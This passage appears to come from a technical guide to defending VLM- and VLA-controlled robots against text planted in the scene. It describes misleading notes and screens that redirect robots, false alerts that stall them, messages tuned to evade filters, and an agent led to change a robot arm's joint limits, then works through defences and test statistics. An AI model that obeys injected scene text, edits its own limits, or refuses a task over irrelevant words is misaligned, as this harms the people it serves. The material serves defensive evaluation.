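The policy chooses action A_i when mask M_i covers one region of the image, and A_ij when a second mask M_j also covers another. The system returns A_i only if it is within a set margin of A_ij for every M_j. One of the second masks must hide the patch completely, so A_i has to be close to an action the policy chose without seeing the patch.

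This reasoning does not depend on what the patch looks like, so in principle it also applies to text or an arrow on a small screen. It guarantees only that the action is close to one chosen from a masked image, so the policy may still fail its task. The defence also adds computing time, because with 16 masks, checking every combination takes up to 137 predictions (one with no mask, 16 with one and 120 with two) instead of the usual one.

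The size limit is a greater problem for displays. A 42-inch screen that fills 5% of the image at 3.4 metres fills about 20% at 1.7 metres. A mask large enough to cover the screen could also hide a person standing in front of it, or the object the robot is supposed to pick up.

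## Defences in the policy and the control system

A robot should act on a true warning, such as a wet-floor notice, and ignore a false order, but a filter that covers the screen removes both. A robot that ignores all writing will pass a test that contains only false orders, so tests of a defence also have to measure how the robot responds to true warnings.

### True warnings and false orders

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this problem "trust boundary confusion". A trust boundary separates inputs that may give a system orders from inputs that the system should treat only as data. Chang and colleagues give the example of a sign that tells a car to turn right. The sign might direct the car around a roadblock, advertise a car park or send the car off a cliff.

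The researchers built a benchmark that pairs each scene and user instruction with both helpful and misleading text. One part covers household robot tasks, and the other covers a program that edits photographs on request. In the editing part, a helpful text might be a notice forbidding changes, and a misleading one might be an instruction to make a different edit. They tested seven VLMs on 250 editing cases and 100 robot cases, and counted a text as followed if the model's plan came closer to the text's instruction than to the user's.

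Most of the models could read the text over 80% of the time, but it rarely changed their plans. An attack success rate alone can be misleading, as GPT-5's results show. In the main comparison, misleading text never changed GPT-5's plan, and helpful text changed it in only 3.7% of cases, so the model was probably ignoring nearly all the text.

The defence makes three separate requests to the same VLM. In the first, the VLM lists all the writing and symbols in the image. In the second, it compares that list with the user's instruction and uses safety rules written for the setting to classify the text as helpful or misleading. In the third, it produces the plan. If the text was classified as misleading, the third request includes an instruction to disregard it.

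The table shows how often each model followed misleading text, then how often it followed helpful text. The figures appear to come from the editing task.

| Model | No defence | Listing only | Judging only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% / 65.0% | 2.4% / 70.7% | 1.8% / 97.0% | 0.7% / 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% / 3.7% | 3.5% / 21.3% | 2.9% / 66.0% | 0.0% / 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% / 45.3% | 36.0% / 52.0% | 0.4% / 0.1% | 0.7% / 100.0% |
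| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% / 9.3% | 29.1% / 28.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.3% / 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% / 2.0% | 5.8% / 1.7% | 3.1% / 70.7% | 0.7% / 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% / 5.0% | 6.0% / 0.1% | 6.0% / 4.0% | 2.3% / 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% / 3.0% | 4.0% / 1.7% | 2.0% / 1.7% | 0.0% / 38.0% |

Using only one part of the defence can be worse than using none. Listing the text without judging it made Gemini and Claude follow misleading text much more often, presumably because it drew their attention to words they would otherwise have passed over. Judging the text without listing it first made the same two models ignore almost all helpful text. A simpler defence, a classifier that removed every instruction it found in the image, reduced the rates at which GPT-4o followed misleading and helpful text to zero. With the full defence, misleading text succeeded in an average of 2.46%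 of cases across the editing and robot tasks.

Chang and colleagues also tried the defence on a real robot arm with GPT-4o as its planner. In one case, a user told the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, unaware of a handwritten note saying that the paint was still wet. The undefended planner ignored the note and moved the toy, while the defended one raised an alert. In the other, an artwork near the arm happened to include words about stopping. The undefended planner took them as a safety message and refused the task, but the defended planner completed it. These are single demonstrations without trial counts, but they show that the same model can ignore relevant text and act on irrelevant text.

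The benchmark leaves out the hardest case, a misleading text in the form of a helpful one, such as a false note about wet paint. Its misleading texts are mostly instructions to do a new task, while its helpful ones are prohibitions or warnings, so the judging step may be able to separate them by form. If the judging step accepts a false note, the defence removes the user's instruction and the planner works from the note alone. An attacker who gets past the judging step could therefore gain more control than they would have over an undefended robot.

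The judging step can catch some false claims by checking them against the rest of the image. In a simulated drone landing modelled on the one in *CHAI*, it rejected a sign that called a crowded roof safe, because the people were visible. This check is less useful when a sign says that paint is wet or a motor is overheating, because wet paint looks much the same as dry paint, and a hot motor much the same as a cool one. Chang and colleagues argue that an attack is harder when it has to get past two steps, but they didn't test text written to get past both. The two extra requests add a delay, which is a bigger problem for driving a car than for editing photos.

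### A warning in the prompt or a second check

Many operators will start with a simpler defence, such as a warning to ignore text in the scene. Samarakoon and colleagues tested this warning and also a second check of each plan. For the check, the same model received a new request with the image, the operator's command and the proposed plan, but none of the earlier conversation. It had to say whether the plan followed the command and correct the plan if it didn't. The table shows the attack success rate over all 20 notes.

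| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

Neither defence reduced the models' success on the sorting task when the note was a harmless greeting. Which defence worked better depended on the model. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that the warning helped Gemini more than GPT-4o because it reinforced Gemini's tendency to explicitly reject notes.

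On GPT-4o, about 120 attacks succeeded despite the warning. Of these, 60 came from the two notes that still worked every time when the command spelled out the sorting rule.

With Gemini, the second check failed mostly on notes about safety. With GPT-4o, it failed mostly on notes that claimed authority when the command included the full rule. One likely reason is that the checking model received the same photograph, so the note could mislead it too. A checker given only the command and the plan would not see the note. It could tell that "go to the side door" does not match "take the parcel to reception", but it would also reject a justified detour.

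Some of the notes that still worked, such as the false report that a basket was out of service, are messages a robot should heed when they are true. A stronger warning might stop the remaining attacks, but it could also make the robot ignore real notices.

### The cost of ignoring alerts

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, measured this drawback for speech. Their attacker plays a short safety alert near a robot, for example through a hidden speaker. Speech recognition turns the alert into text, and the robot's model treats it as genuine and stops the task. This is a denial-of-service attack, meaning one that makes a system unavailable, and it requests nothing that a safety rule would forbid.

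The experiments used a simulated household robot, generated pictures of rooms and four VLMs. Steinberg and Gal compared a standing instruction that treated audio as trustworthy with six that told the model to be more careful. The table covers the five most effective alerts and four of the six cautious instructions. The first figure in each cell is how often the robot stopped. The second also counts cases in which it called a person unnecessarily or acknowledged the alert instead of continuing its task.

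| Standing instruction | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Nano | InternVL3.5-38B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust audio | 71% / 77% | 70% / 70% | 45% / 45% | 84% / 96% |
| Obey registered voices only | 39% / 44% | 41% / 75% | 57% / 59% | 94% / 100% |
| Check audio against the camera | 13% / 31% | 10% / 11% | 71% / 71% | 28% / 86% |
| Require several signals within five seconds | 0% / 39% | 0% / 5% | 30% / 32% | 6% / 87% |
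| Treat all audio as unreliable | 5% / 5% | 2% / 27% | 30% / 34% | 10% / 98% |

Telling Qwen that audio was unreliable cut its stops from 84% to 10%, but it then spent most of its turns acknowledging the alert and explaining that it would not act on it. Some of this disruption occurred under the same instruction even without an attack, and the attack added only about 31.5 percentage points. Even so, counting only stops would have made the defence look successful. Asking InternVL to check alerts against the camera made it stop more often.

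The instruction to distrust audio also made the models less responsive to real hazards. With it, each of the four models responded to fewer than 7% of real hazard alerts, and GPT-5 Nano responded to only 0.6%. The size of the loss is hard to judge because spoken descriptions of hazards stopped the robots in only 2% to 11% of trials, depending on the hazard, when averaged over all the instructions. Some loss is still to be expected, since a true alert and a false one can contain exactly the same words.

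Two different alerts worked better than one alert repeated. Qwen stopped in 70.0% of trials with a single alert, 45.8% when that alert was repeated, and 90.0% when a different alert was added. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different alerts as independent evidence of an emergency. A screen could easily show several different warnings in turn, so a rule that asks for confirmation should count separate sources rather than messages.

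The study did not test text on screens. Robots that use OCR pass scene text to the model much as the study's robot passed on speech, so a similar trade-off seems likely. Steinberg and Gal conclude that changing the prompt cannot resolve the trade-off. They recommend checks outside the model but have not yet tested them.

### Limiting what each source can change

The operator can limit the damage a false notice can do by deciding in advance which parts of the robot's behaviour each source may influence. If that damage is small, the robot doesn't need to know whether a notice is true. Security engineers call this approach privilege control, and it depends on provenance, a record of which source a piece of information came from.

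Labelling each instruction's source in the prompt is not enough, so software outside the model has to enforce the limits. In one version of their test, Steinberg and Gal labelled the attacker's speech as coming from an unknown speaker and the operator's as verified. Compared with a single unlabelled audio stream, this reduced InternVL's stop rate from 11.8% to 4.9% but slightly increased Gemini's and Qwen's.

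Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, describe such a system. Before a task begins, software turns the operator's request into a structured mission, which the operator confirms and signs digitally. The mission lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, limits on quantities such as speed and force, and an expiry time. The signature lets the robot detect any later change. The planner is still free to propose anything, but its proposal, z_t, runs only if it passes two checks:

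Auth(M, z_t, x_t) = 1 and Safe(z_t, x_t) = 1

M is the signed mission and x_t is the robot's current state, including its position. The first check compares each part of the proposal with the mission, and the second tests for physical danger. Both are separate from the planner, so text that misleads the planner does not change their rules.

In Chepuri and Srivastava's main example, a hospital robot has to take medicine to one nurse station and reads on a notice that the station has closed and another is accepting deliveries. The route to the other station is safe, so a collision check would allow it. The authorisation check rejects the new destination because text from a camera may describe the surroundings but cannot alter the mission. If the station really has closed, the operator has to sign a new mission.

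A lobby robot could use a similar rule, under which text in the scene may slow or stop the robot but not change its destination. If the operator has signed an order to take a parcel to reception, text on a screen could stop the robot on the way but could not send it elsewhere.

| Text on the lobby screen | Planner's proposal | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to use the side door | Go to the side door | Reject | The robot continues to reception or asks the operator |
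| False notice that reception has moved | Go to the side door | Reject | The same |
| True notice of a wet floor | Drive more slowly | Accept | The parcel arrives a little later |
| False emergency alert | Stop | Accept | The robot stands in the lobby |

The rule treats the false order and the false notice alike because the software compares destinations without interpreting the wording. This is an advantage over filters that look for commands. The software also doesn't need to work out which words influenced the planner, since any attempt to change the destination fails unless the new destination is in the signed mission.

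The last row is still a successful denial-of-service attack. The operator can limit it by letting scene text stop the robot for only a short time and then ignoring further stops from the same kind of source for a while. If the robot stops for S seconds and then ignores such text for W seconds, the attacker can take up at most this share of its time:

S / (S + W)

If the robot stops for 30 seconds when it reads a warning and then ignores written warnings for 10 minutes, false warnings can keep it stopped for at most 30/630 of the time, or about 5%. During those 10 minutes it would also ignore true written warnings and have to rely on its other sensors. A shorter interval makes the robot more responsive to real notices but also easier to delay. Written instructions to slow down need a similar limit, since a robot moving at a tenth of its normal speed may be almost as useless as one standing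 still.

Chepuri and Srivastava tested their authorisation check with two language models as planners, using ready-made text that imitated camera readings, speech or printed notes. In 240 trials, the planners proposed an action outside the mission 109 times, and the check rejected all 109, whichever planner proposed them. Qwen2.5 7B followed the injected text in 83.3% of trials with fixed messages, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18.3%.

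The perfect score is less informative than it looks, because a fixed rule will always reject a destination that the mission does not contain. Whether the mission matches the operator's intent matters more. In an early run, the check accepted an unwanted return to base because nobody had specified that the battery must be low. Adding the condition fixed that case, but a robot with many tasks will need many such conditions. The check also accepted all seven legitimate actions in the test, but seven is too few to estimate reliably how often the system would block useful work.

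False information can still get past the check if it changes what the robot believes about its surroundings. The check can confirm that the robot is carrying the authorised parcel only if the robot has identified the parcel correctly. A misleading sticker, like those in the simulated homes, could defeat the check by labelling another box as the authorised parcel. Chepuri and Srivastava assume that the robot's estimate of its own state is trustworthy and exclude attacks on that estimate from their proofs.

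An attacker can also influence choices that the mission leaves open. If the operator has authorised two corridors, a screen can steer the robot into either one. Narrower missions leave fewer such choices but make the robot ask for help more often.

The authorisation software can also fail. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend that the robot reject ordinary actions when the software crashes or cannot verify a signature, because running the planner's raw output would remove the protection. This makes the software another possible cause of downtime, so they authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or returning to a marked safe position.

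### Authenticated instructions

Signed missions work because the robot is told in advance whose signatures to accept. Burbano and colleagues object that this approach suits only highly constrained settings. A smart speaker can recognise the members of a household, but a car on a public road or a robot in a disaster zone has to deal with unregistered people. They cite videos of self-driving cars struggling to follow flaggers' directions. In their view, a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its physical state, surroundings and mission.

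The objection is strong for self-driving cars but much weaker for an office delivery robot. The company that runs the robot knows who may send it somewhere, and a building manager who wants to close a door can send a signed update through the robot's command server. The lobby screen can still show the message to human visitors without the robot having to obey it.

A rule that lets strangers restrict the robot but not redirect it also answers part of the objection. A flagger could stop a car without being on any list. The rule fails when the flagger waves the car into the oncoming lane, because that instruction permits something the car would normally avoid. The car would then need other evidence, such as cones, a blocked lane and a clear path, or have to call a remote operator. These checks do not prove the flagger is genuine, but they make deception harder and reduce the harm if it succeeds.

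Authentication also has to happen before the text reaches the model. When instructed to obey only registered voices, Qwen stopped in 94% of trials, more than with no defence. Steinberg and Gal point out that a model cannot verify a voice from a written transcript. Similarly, a planner cannot tell who wrote a sentence on a screen from its text alone, even if the sentence names the operator. Software has to verify the source separately and prevent unverified text from gaining the operator's privileges.

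A valid signature is not enough if an attacker can reuse it. Chepuri and Srivastava include a single-use mission number, an expiry time and the robot's identity in each order, so an old order cannot send the robot out again and a different robot cannot use it. A static signed code on a screen would lack the protection against reuse, because anyone could photograph it and display it elsewhere.

### Training and action limits for VLAs

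Most of these checks need a written plan, which a VLA may not produce. An operator can try training the model to resist on-screen content, monitoring its movements, or limiting what those movements can do.

Liu and colleagues catalogued 61 defences for robots that use large AI models, up to August 2026, and found that they focused mainly on checking actions and protecting robots while they run. The count reflects research interest and doesn't measure how well the defences would work against a screen. None of the VLA studies described so far trained a policy to resist text on a display.

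In principle, developers could do this by adding screens to the training images. If d is the content of a screen and a* is the correct action in that scene, the training would minimise the error:

L = E[‖π(l, o ⊕ d) − a*‖²]

Here o ⊕ d is the camera image with the screen added, and E is the average over the training examples. When the screen shows an advertisement or a false order, a* is the same as without the screen. When it shows a true warning, a* should be slower or more cautious. Without examples of true warnings, the policy would learn to ignore screens altogether. In adversarial training, a tougher version of the method, the developer searches for the screen content that causes the largest error and trains on that.

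Even balanced training cannot teach a policy to distinguish a true warning from an identical false one. Such training might work better against arrows, patches and unrelated text, where the correct response is nearly always to continue the task. Steinberg and Gal warn that training language models to keep working despite false alerts would need data from each type of deployment, could weaken responses to real hazards and would have to be repeated after each model update. The same concerns would apply to VLAs.

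General safety training is no substitute for specific defences against injected instructions. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen3-VL-32B from which other developers had removed much of the safety training. False alerts stopped it in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary version. At least in Qwen, the weakness seems to come from the model's general tendency to follow instructions.

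An action monitor works after the policy has chosen a movement. It can replace an unacceptable action with a permitted one:

a′_t = C(a_t, x_t)

The monitoring software (C) might reduce the speed to a set maximum, stop an arm before it enters a forbidden area, or open the gripper if the force becomes too high. If the policy produces chunks of actions, the monitor should check each action just before it runs, because a person may have stepped in the way since the policy computed the chunk.

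The physics of a speed limit is easy to calculate. A robot of mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of ½mv², and its stopping distance is:

vτ + v² / (2b)

Here τ is the reaction time and b is the braking deceleration. A 60 kg delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s has 67.5 joules of kinetic energy. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², it needs about 1.4 metres to stop. At 0.5 m/s it has 7.5 joules and stops within 23 cm. The lower speed limit reduces the harm from a collision whether the cause was a written order, a computed patch or an ordinary mistake.

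A speed limit slows a robot that obeys the lobby screen, but the robot will still take the parcel to the side door. A boundary around the route to reception would stop that diversion, but the attacker could still send the robot anywhere inside the boundary, including in front of a lift. Chepuri and Srivastava illustrated this gap with 11 unauthorised but physically safe actions, chosen so that a safety check alone would allow them. The safety check allowed all 11, while the full system blocked them all.

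Limits for a particular task can be tighter than general safety limits. A fast arm movement may be acceptable in an empty cell but not when the arm is passing a cup to someone. In Chepuri and Srivastava's tests of such limits, injected text led Qwen2.5 7B to exceed a limit set for the mission in all 20 trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 3 of 20. The check rejected all of these actions. The planners were language models, but a controller could apply the same limits to a VLA's motor commands because it can measure speed, force and position without a written plan.

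The model must not be able to edit the software or files that set the robot's limits, because an injected instruction could lead it to change those limits. When Sun and Zhang tested coding agents with a robot arm, a false email led an agent to change one of the arm's joint limits.

Limits also do little about a robot that stops working. Steinberg and Gal cite FreezeVLA, an attack that used computed images to paralyse VLAs in 76.2% of cases. An action monitor can restrict movement but cannot supply movement the policy fails to produce. It could raise an alarm when the robot makes no progress, so that a person or a simpler program can take over. If the monitor stops the robot at the edge of its permitted area, that edge must not run through a fire exit or a traffic lane.

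## A worked threat model and acceptance test

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry medicines from its pharmacy to the wards. A VLM planner chooses each step from the camera images, and the robot passes a public screen in the waiting area 40 times a day. The robot has to read text because it finds rooms by their door signs and should respect notices about wet floors and closed corridors. The case is invented, and a real assessor would replace every figure about the hospital with a measurement.

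### The threat model and the defences

| Part | Entry for the hospital robot |
|---|---|
| Assets | Medicines, the patients waiting for them, clear corridors, nurses' time |
| Who controls the screen | A signage company that sells slots to advertisers; a visitor could also hold up a phone |
| Route | Screen, camera image, text filter, planner, mission check, navigation software |
| Attacker's goals | Stop the robot, or send it to the wrong ward |
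| Worst credible harm | A patient gets an urgent dose too late |
| Assumptions | The attacker cannot change the robot's software, its camera feed or the pharmacy's orders; the medicine drawer opens only with a staff card |

The locked drawer makes theft unlikely, so the main harm is delay. A robot that stops beside the screen can delay a dose as much as one that goes to the wrong ward, so the hospital cannot treat stopping as safe.

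The screen is on wheels and staff often move it, so a map of known screens would not reliably mask it. The hospital chooses four other defences.

| Defence | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Paints over text that a scoring model rates as a hostile instruction | False facts, wording tuned to evade the filter, arrows and computed patches |
| Signed mission | Rejects any destination that the pharmacy did not authorise | Other wards on the same delivery round; needless stops |
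| Limit on stops | Lets a written warning stop the robot for 30 seconds, then ignores such warnings for 10 minutes | Short delays; true warnings during the 10 minutes |
| Late-delivery alarm | Alerts the pharmacy when a delivery is 10 minutes late | The delay up to that point, and the time a person needs to respond |

The alarm works whatever caused the delay, including a flat battery.

### The risk of one pass

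A message on the screen causes harm only if it gets through four stages, so the risk per pass is a product of conditional probabilities:

p = P(L) · P(F | L) · P(C | L, F) · P(A | L, F, C)

L means that the planner's camera captures the message legibly, F that the filter misses it, C that the planner follows it, and A that the rest of the software allows the resulting action. The table compares a ready-made message with one the attacker has tuned against this robot.

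| | Ready-made message, wrong ward | Ready-made message, needless stop | Tuned message, wrong ward | Tuned message, needless stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text is legible | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Filter misses it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Planner complies | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Action permitted | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Risk per pass | 0.12% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 57.6% |

Some of these assumptions have a loose basis in published results. Samarakoon and colleagues tested printed notes that redirected two of their three planners in just under 30% of trials, and the most successful note averaged 80% across all three. In Li and colleagues' smart-glasses study, 0% to 18% of the successful attacks still worked with the text filter, depending on the task. The 0.9 reflects Dorzhiev's finding that two disguises got past his filter almost every time. The 0.05 allows for the chance that the message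 names another ward on the same round.

An attacker who tunes the message's wording multiplies the risk of a wrong delivery by 24, because the filter and the planner both respond to wording. The mission check still blocks 95% of wrong destinations, so the hospital would probably gain more by signing a separate mission for each ward than by buying a better filter. Neither measure does much about needless stops, and only the time limit and the alarm contain the harm they cause.

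The product is accurate only if the team measures each probability on messages that got through the earlier stages. A heavily disguised message might pass the filter because it is hard to read, and then fail to influence the planner for the same reason. A message that looks like an ordinary hospital notice might pass the filter and influence the planner. Multiplying separately measured averages would overstate the risk in the first case and understate it in the second.

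All these figures apply only when a hostile message is on the screen. The hospital has no data on how often that will happen, and multiplying by a guess would make the result look more precise than it is.

### The risk over many passes

If passes were independent, the chance of at least one wrong delivery in k passes would be:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With the ready-made message and p = 0.12% per pass, the chance of at least one success is 4.7% over a day of 40 passes and about 70% over 25 days, if the passes are independent. But passes of the same screen are not independent, because the message, filter, planner and mission rules stay the same. In the experiment by Samarakoon and colleagues, some notes worked in every repeat of a condition and others in none.

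Suppose only legibility varies from pass to pass, and the other three stages always treat a given message the same way. The chance that a message can get through those three stages is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.15%. That is also roughly the chance of any wrong delivery that day, far below the 4.7% under independence. If the message does get through, it causes a wrong delivery on every pass where it is legible, or about 32 of 40. The expected number of wrong deliveries per day is 0.048 under both assumptions, but dependence concentrates them in a few days instead of spreading them across many. An alarm after the first wrong delivery is much more valuable under dependence, since it could prevent most of the rest.

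An attacker who changes the message after each pass gets another chance to succeed and can keep using any version that works. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* describes US AI Safety Institute tests of software agents where repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Two independent attempts, each with a 57% chance of success, would have an 82% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts therefore seem to have been strongly correlated, with some attacks working easily and others failing repeatedly.

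### The cost of false alarms

The robot reads about 2,000 harmless texts a day, including door signs, posters and advertisements. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of them and hospital staff have to check each flag, they make 20 needless checks a day. At four minutes each, these take 80 minutes.

Nearly all alarms would be false, because hostile messages are rare. If one appeared every 100 days, the filter would raise about 2,000 false alarms for each hostile message. *The First Positive* (2022) gives a medical example of the same effect. If a condition affects one person in 250,000 and a test wrongly flags one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of the test's positive results are correct.

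Making the filter less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. If the miss rate for ready-made messages doubled to 20%, the risk of a wrong delivery would rise from 0.12% to 0.24% per pass. The hospital might accept that in exchange for far fewer interruptions, because the mission check blocks most wrong destinations.

The 2,000 readings also include many repeats. If the filter flags one door sign that the robot passes 20 times a day, that sign alone could cause all 20 interventions, and staff could fix the problem by replacing it. The team should therefore record which texts cause alarms as well as the number of alarms.

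### Designing the acceptance test

In their survey of attacks on robots, Liu and colleagues recommend testing first in a simulator, then with real sensors, and finally on a real robot in a closed loop, where each movement changes the next image. The hospital can follow that order and find obvious failures in the cheap early stages.

#### Harmless text and true warnings

The hospital wants no more than one false alarm a day. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 daily readings are of permanent signs. The team can photograph all of these from several positions and correct every false alarm. The other 200 are of changing notices and advertisements, for which one false alarm a day is a rate of 0.5%. To support that rate, the filter needs to pass about 600 different harmless texts without a false alarm.

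The test also needs true warnings, such as notices about wet floors, closed corridors and isolation rooms. Chang and colleagues use "fail-closed" for errors where a system ignores a sign it should have followed, and "fail-open" for errors where it follows a misleading one. The hospital should report the two kinds of error separately.

A false warning can be worded exactly like a true one, so the same pass criterion should apply to both. The robot may stop for up to 30 seconds, but it must keep its destination.

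#### A real display

The team then puts messages on the hospital's own screen and photographs them with the robot's camera at every combination of four distances, three brightness levels and two angles, which gives 24 settings. At each setting, the planner first has to read the text aloud to confirm that it is legible.

Testing at only one distance can mislead. In the smart-glasses tests by Li and colleagues, distance mattered most. The attack success rate on GPT-4o fell from 26% at 1 metre to 5% at 2 metres and zero at 2.5 metres, so a test at 2.5 metres alone would have made it look immune. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the rate fell from 67% at 1 metre to 29% at 2.5 metres. Dim light and a 45-degree angle reduced Qwen's rate by only 7 and 9 percentage points. These results are for paper, so the hospital needs its own tests of screen brightness. A very bright screen might wash out its own text in the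 image, while a dimmer one might be easier to read.

#### Closed-loop runs

Next, the robot drives the real route with dummy medicines while the screen shows a different message on each run. At five minutes a run, 300 runs take 25 hours. Liu and colleagues advise low speed and force, soft targets and an emergency stop that works independently of the robot's software. They also recommend measuring attacks on tasks the robot completes when it isn't under attack, so that ordinary failures don't count as successful attacks.

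The survey separates two success rates:

P-ASR = plans that adopt the attacker's goal / runs

E-ASR = runs that end in the attacker's goal / runs

If 30 of the 300 plans named the wrong ward and 3 runs ended there, P-ASR would be 10% and E-ASR 1%. The difference shows how much the hospital depends on the mission check and navigation software. A team that recorded only E-ASR might not realise that loosening the mission rules could increase wrong deliveries up to tenfold. The team should also count needless stops and measure each delay, because neither rate includes them unless the attacker's goal was to stop the robot.

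#### An adaptive attacker

A fixed set of messages mostly tests whether the robot resists attacks that its developer could have anticipated. NIST reports that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier attacks on software agents much better than its predecessor, but that attacks succeeded far more often when testers developed new ones for that model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found a similar gap for two defences that rely on how the prompt is written. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while a search tailored to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human testers also found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other.

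The hospital should therefore give a separate team the filter, the mission rules and a copy of the planner, and agree in advance how many attempts the team may make. The number of attempts affects the results even for the newest models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the full budget. Results from an adaptive attack are hard to interpret if the budget is not reported.

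The attackers should also try simple messages, because adding elements to a message can make it less effective. In a photo-editing test on GPT-4o, Chang and colleagues found that plain misleading text succeeded 7.8% of the time. Combining two persuasion techniques raised the rate to 28.7%, but adding warning words and a symbol to that combination lowered it to 4.7%.

The team will probably find messages that the planner obeys, so the hospital also needs to know what happens after the planner obeys one. Chepuri and Srivastava design for a planner that may be completely hostile, and the team can test the mission check on the same assumption by replacing the planner with a small program that proposes thousands of wrong destinations, expired missions and excessive speeds. This takes little effort, needs no screen and directly tests the stage that does most to prevent wrong deliveries.

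### What zero successes prove

Suppose none of the 300 closed-loop runs ends at the wrong ward. The true rate could still be above zero. If each run has the same chance p of failure and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact formula for small medical trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend 3/n to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 patients. For the hospital, 300 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, that result would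 have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

#### Counting independent trials

When Samarakoon and colleagues masked all text, no attack succeeded in 5,400 trials. If the trials were independent, that would give an upper bound of 0.06% on the attack success rate, but each of the 60 attack images was used in 90 of them (three models, three commands and ten repeats).

| What counts as one trial | Number | 95% upper bound |
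|---|---|---|
| Every response | 5,400 | 0.06% |
| Each distinct condition, for one model | 180 | 1.7% |
| Each attack image | 60 | 5% |
| Each note | 20 | 14% |

The 5% figure applies best to masking, because the OCR software had only those 60 images to search. Each note had the same printed text in the same position in all three table layouts, so if the layout makes little difference to the software, the 60 images are closer to 20 separate trials.

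Statisticians use the design effect to describe cases between full independence and pure repetition. *GYROval* (2026), a study of how to evaluate language models, gives the formula, from which the effective number of trials follows:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

Here m is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for independent trials to 1 for exact repeats. With m = 90 for the masking test and ρ = 0.5, the 5,400 trials are equivalent to about 119 independent ones, which gives an upper bound of roughly 2.5%. The hospital cannot estimate ρ from a test with no successes, because every result is the same, but it can use the results of trials run without the defence as a guide.

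Ignoring such groups can make a result look much more precise than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the margin of error on one reading test became about three times as large after accounting for questions that shared a passage. For the hospital, 300 different messages shown once each are much better evidence than 10 messages shown 30 times each.

#### Using the bound

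The hospital can also choose the failure rate it wants to rule out and calculate how many runs that requires. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 independent runs with no failures. Ruling out a rate above the calculated 0.12% would take about 2,500 such runs, or more than 200 hours of driving. For rare failures, testing each stage separately is more practical, although the hospital must accept the uncertainty in combining the results.

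An upper bound is not an estimate of the risk. Suppose one filter misses nothing in 60 images, which gives an upper bound of 5%, and another misses 20 hostile texts in 1,000, a rate of 2%. Entering 5% and 2% into the risk calculation would make the first filter look worse only because its test was smaller. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that upper bounds used out of caution can backfire in this way in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information and carrying the full uncertainty through those calculations.

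The bound also applies only to messages like those in the test. An attacker does not choose messages at random, so 300 clean runs with ready-made messages do not establish a 1% limit for tuned ones. If one message succeeds, the hospital should not dismiss it as one failure in 300, because an attacker can show that message all day. The team should fix the cause and retest with new messages, since a developer can easily adjust a filter to catch the old ones.

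### Signs of a misleading test

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging reports of harm in medicine, advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when they found none. Applying the same check to robot tests reveals several weaknesses.

- **The team typed the messages into the planner.** *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) added hostile text directly to the robot's list of observations and describes its success rates as an upper bound, because real text recognition makes errors. Such a test says nothing about the camera or an image filter.
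- **Nobody ran the test without the defence.** If the attacks also fail on the unprotected robot, their failure on the protected one is no evidence that the defence works.
- **The robot barely works.** A robot that refuses every task never goes to the wrong ward. The report should give the completion rate with and without the defence, along with the added delay.
- **The scoring excuses some wrong actions.** In one of their tasks, Li and colleagues counted a wrong direction as a successful attack only if the model did not attribute its answer to the sign. For a robot, a wrong turn is a failure whether or not the planner explains it.
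- **The judge shares the planner's weaknesses.** Liu and colleagues point out that a monitor from the same model family, or one that receives the same corrupted information, may make the same mistake. The hospital should measure the robot's final position directly.
- **The settings differ from those in use.** Testers sometimes lower a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to get consistent results. Miller advises against this because it can change the model's behaviour as well as the spread of its scores.
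- **The software has changed since the test.** A new planner, camera or filter can change any of the four probabilities.
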